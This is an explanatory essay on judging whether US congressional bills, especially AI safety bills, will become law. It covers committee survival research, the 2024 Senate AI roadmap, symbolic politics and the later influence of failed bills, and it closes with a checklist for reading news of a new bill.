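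Statements, frameworks and drafts come before a bill is introduced. Nobody keeps a full list of them, so their success rate is unknown. The stage a proposal has reached is only a rough guide to its prospects. A draft by the Senate majority leader may have a better chance of becoming law than a bill introduced by a junior member of the minority.

In *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012) followed 51,762 House bills from 1993 to early 2011. Committees sent 13% of them to the floor. Majority-party bills were roughly two to five times as likely as minority-party bills to get that far. The researchers then tried to predict which House bills from 2009 and 2010 had survived committee. A model using facts such as the sponsor's party and committee seats found 119 of the 828 survivors. When they added the wording of the bills and estimates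 of how committee members would vote, the model found 314, but it also wrongly predicted that 120 other bills had survived. A bill's content therefore helps predict its survival, but even the better model missed most of the survivors.

Observers learn less from the number of cosponsors than from who they are. The Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of Senate Bills* warns against treating cosponsorship as a vote for the bill. *Determinants of legislative success* found that, after accounting for other factors, the number of cosponsors had no significant effect on whether a House bill got out of committee. It found the same for the sponsor's party, which is hard to reconcile with Yano and colleagues' figures, so its result on cosponsors should be treated with some caution. *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, 2022) found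 that bipartisan lawmakers are more successful, but it compared members, so it can't show how much one more cosponsor would help a particular bill.

A hearing shows that a committee chair is interested in a subject, but often not in a particular bill. Hearings that aren't about legislation make up a growing share of committee activity, according to Brookings' *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*. LegBranch's *The Number of Hearings Is Going Down* quotes three political scientists who found that committees spend much less time examining proposed solutions than they did in the 1970s. A hearing on the text of a numbered bill is therefore a better sign of progress than a hearing on the future of AI.

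Senate passage is usually a better sign than House passage that a bill will become law, probably because it tends to take votes from both parties, although it was not enough to make the DEFIANCE Act law in 2024. Volden and Wiseman found that 28% of House-passed bills became law on their own in each of the three Congresses from 2017 to 2022, while more than half got no action in the Senate. Their figures imply that between 46% and 64% of Senate-passed bills became law on their own.

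Failure is easy to overlook because Congress seldom votes a bill down. Of about 58,600 bills from 1999 to 2010, about 85% got no major action and only 133 lost a vote (POPVOX, 2011).

Even after a bill becomes law, it still has to be enforced, and it may first need funding and agency rules. Congress can authorise spending in one law without providing the money, which takes a separate appropriation. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, but Congress appropriated only about $9 billion. The Take It Down Act's duty to remove images began a year after President Trump signed it, and Colorado's original AI Act never took effect.

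### Why ten bills may be no better than one

A long list of new bills can make a law look likely even when each bill has little chance. Suppose ten AI bills each have a 2% chance of becoming law. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one becomes law is about 18% (1 − 0.98^10).

But the bills' chances of passing are rarely independent. Suppose all ten bills need the same slot on the Senate floor, and there is only a 5% chance that the majority leader will open one. Then the chance that any of them becomes law can't exceed 5%, however many bills there are.

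If only one bill can use the slot, the original 2% must also be wrong, because the ten chances can't add up to more than 5% and so average at most 0.5%. The bills could each have a 2% chance only if several could pass together. For example, if the leader used the slot for a package and included each bill with a probability of 40%, each would have a 2% chance (5% × 40%), but the chance that at least one became law would still be just under 5%.

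An eleventh bill would raise the chance of a law from 18% to 20% in the independent case and add almost nothing in the others. If the leader became twice as likely to open the slot, the chance of a law would double. A wave of new bills might persuade a leader to open it, but the leader's change of mind would be a better sign of progress than the bills themselves.

The AI safety proposals of September 2026 competed for the same floor time and faced the same opponents, so together they were closer to one chance to pass a law than to ten independent chances.

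### The Senate's AI plans of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, who controlled the Senate floor as Democratic majority leader, formed a working group on AI with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. That autumn they hosted nine "AI Insight Forums" (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, 2024). More than 150 experts from companies, universities and civil society took part. The senators also held the first classified briefing for the whole Senate that dealt only with AI.

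On 15 May 2024 the Senate AI Working Group published a 31-page roadmap. It called for $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence, and supported a federal privacy law and more transparency about AI systems. The group presented these as areas of consensus that deserved consideration "in the 118th Congress and beyond". The group promised no particular bill or vote, so the roadmap was a step that comes before a bill is introduced, even though some of the bills it supported were further along.

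Miller and Hendrix's *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (2024) collected reactions to the roadmap, including some praise from industry, notably from IBM's chief executive. Critics objected to its focus on innovation and its lack of detail, according to Frazier's *The Road to Regulating AI* (2024). The law firm Mintz, in *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024), took the roadmap as a sign that AI was still a top priority for Senate leaders, but thought a comprehensive law unlikely in that Congress. Both judgements were sound; Senate leaders could care a good deal about AI and still be far from passing a law on it.

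The Congress had fewer than eight months left, and in that time it passed no comprehensive privacy law and did not provide the $32 billion. From that October, the government ran on stopgap bills, which mostly continue existing spending. Senate committees approved several AI bills, including Thune and Klobuchar's and the Take It Down Act, but neither of those two became law before the Congress ended. The defence act of December 2024 contained many AI provisions, but so had earlier defence acts, so the roadmap deserves credit only for provisions traceable to it.

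Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a stricter framework in September 2023. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to get a licence from an independent oversight body, and made AI companies legally responsible for harms. The two senators did not turn the whole framework into a bill during that Congress. Their 2025 testing bill also involves outside scrutiny of advanced AI, but the shared aim and sponsors don't show that the senators reused the framework's text.

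Later sponsors made more obvious use of the bills from those years. Thune and Klobuchar revised theirs for the 2026 talks, and the shared AI research resource, which the roadmap supported, became part of the American Leadership in AI Act. The roadmap also favoured considering legislation on sexual deepfakes, a month before Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act, but the school incidents and the families' campaign are enough to explain that law.

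The forums may even have delayed legislation. The number of witnesses at AI hearings peaked in 2023, and the roadmap appeared five months after the last forum. Committees could still write bills in the meantime, and some did, so it is unclear whether they would have achieved more without the forums.

### Can symbolic action calm the public?

The political scientist Murray Edelman thought that visible government action could make people stop demanding change, even if it did little about the problem. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), he distinguished between wanting something tangible from a policy and wanting a sign that the government has dealt with a threat. Officials can give people that sign without providing anything tangible.

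Edelman's main example in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973) was business regulation. He argued that customers would protest if gas and electricity companies could raise prices whenever they liked, but that few do when a state commission approves the same increases. He cited decades of research that found such agencies typically gave consumers very little protection. He thought this kind of reassurance works best when people are anxious and can't easily check the results. Officials don't have to lie to provide it, because the most powerful symbols come from people who believe in them.

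AI safety seems to meet both of Edelman's conditions. Many people worry about it, and few could judge whether a testing programme makes a catastrophe less likely. But Edelman was mostly writing about laws and permanent agencies, which are much more substantial than a new bill. He also thought that people directly affected by a problem would judge by what they could see. Residents who want a traffic light know whether they have one. Similarly, news of a bill is unlikely to reassure a family if a fake nude of their daughter is still online.

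The evidence on the argument as a whole is thin. *Symbolic Policy* studies European governments' responses to Covid-19 in 2020 and France's response to the terrorist attacks of 2015. It argues that leaders used symbols to foster reassurance and solidarity. Those governments also took drastic practical measures, such as lockdowns and a state of emergency, so it is hard to tell how much of any reassurance came from the symbols.

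Officials and organised groups have shown little sign of calm about AI. Most groups that responded to the roadmap were disappointed, committees continued to hold AI hearings, and state legislators introduced nearly twice as many AI bills in 2025 as in 2024. But Edelman was writing about the general public, most of whom probably never heard of the roadmap.

A fall in public concern after a bill is introduced would not prove Edelman right, because Downs would expect interest to fade anyway. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show some people a news story about an AI incident, and show others the same story with an added paragraph saying that senators had introduced a bill. If bills have the effect Edelman described, the second group should be less worried and less interested in further action. A third group could read that Congress had passed a law, which would show whether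 people react to a bill as they would to a law.

### What can a failed bill achieve?

Some failed bills do affect later policy. Evidence of a link could include matching text or a statement from the people who made the policy, but a shared subject alone isn't enough.

The best-documented links between earlier bills and a later law come from a text comparison of the Affordable Care Act. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) matched 312 of the law's 432 substantive sections to 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law on their own.

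One of the matching sections requires employers to give nursing mothers breaks to express milk. Much of its wording appeared in a bill that Senator Jeff Merkley introduced in June 2009, which never left committee. Representative Carolyn Maloney, who sponsored an identical bill in the House, later said on her website that the provision came from their legislation.

Matching text alone is weaker evidence, because two bills may both copy a third source, such as an interest group's draft. A law may also borrow an idea without copying any words. Gelman acknowledges this difficulty in the title of a study of seven landmark laws, *The (Sometimes Untraceable) Origins of Policy Ideas in Congress*.

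A bill can also prompt companies to act before Congress does. After Russian operatives bought political advertisements on Facebook, Klobuchar and two colleagues introduced the Honest Ads Act in October 2017. The bill, which never became law, would have required large platforms to keep a public file of political advertisements. In April 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, endorsed it in the same post that announced identity checks for political advertisers. The link between the bill and the checks is documented but loose, because Facebook had promised more transparency a month before the senators introduced the bill and was also under pressure from investigations and bad publicity.

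The link is stronger for the DREAM Act, which would have given legal status to many immigrants who came to the United States as children. In December 2010 the Senate fell five votes short of ending debate on it. In June 2012 the Obama administration began to protect many of the same people from deportation, using similar conditions, such as arrival before the age of 16. When he announced the policy, President Obama referred to the failed bill and said he was acting when Congress had not. But the protection was only temporary, and the Trump administration tried to end the policy in 2017.

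States can also revive failed bills, as California did after the veto of SB 1047. Members of Congress can then borrow from the result, as Obernolte and Trahan did in their June 2026 draft.

These examples are all known successes, so they can't show how often a failed bill is useful. Wilkerson and colleagues' wider results give a rough idea. Of about 11,000 bills in the Congress of 2009 and 2010, 779 (7%) shared a policy idea with another bill that later became law. Some of these matches may be coincidences or cases where the copying went the other way. But the true share could also be higher, because the study left out subjects such as tariffs and public lands, and any text that a later Congress used. A sponsor's claim that a failed bill "started a conversation" usually can't be checked.

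### A checklist for news of a new bill

1. Find out whether there is a bill with a number. If there is, start from a 2% chance of enactment. Raise that to at most 20% if a committee has sent it to the floor, and to about 30% if one chamber has passed it. Use lower figures if companies, party leaders or the president oppose it.
2. Identify who controls the next step, usually a committee chair or a majority leader, and whether that person has set a date.
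3. Look for cosponsors from the other party, especially on the committee that has the bill, and ignore the length of the list.
4. Check whether the bill is competing with others for the same floor time, and whether one opponent could stop them all. If so, don't add up their chances.
5. Count the weeks left in the Congress. If the sponsors hope to use a larger bill, check whether the people writing it have agreed.
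6. If the bill becomes law, look for the date its duties begin, the agency that will enforce them and an appropriation to pay for the work.
7. If someone credits a failed bill with a later change, ask for matching text or a statement from the people who made the change.
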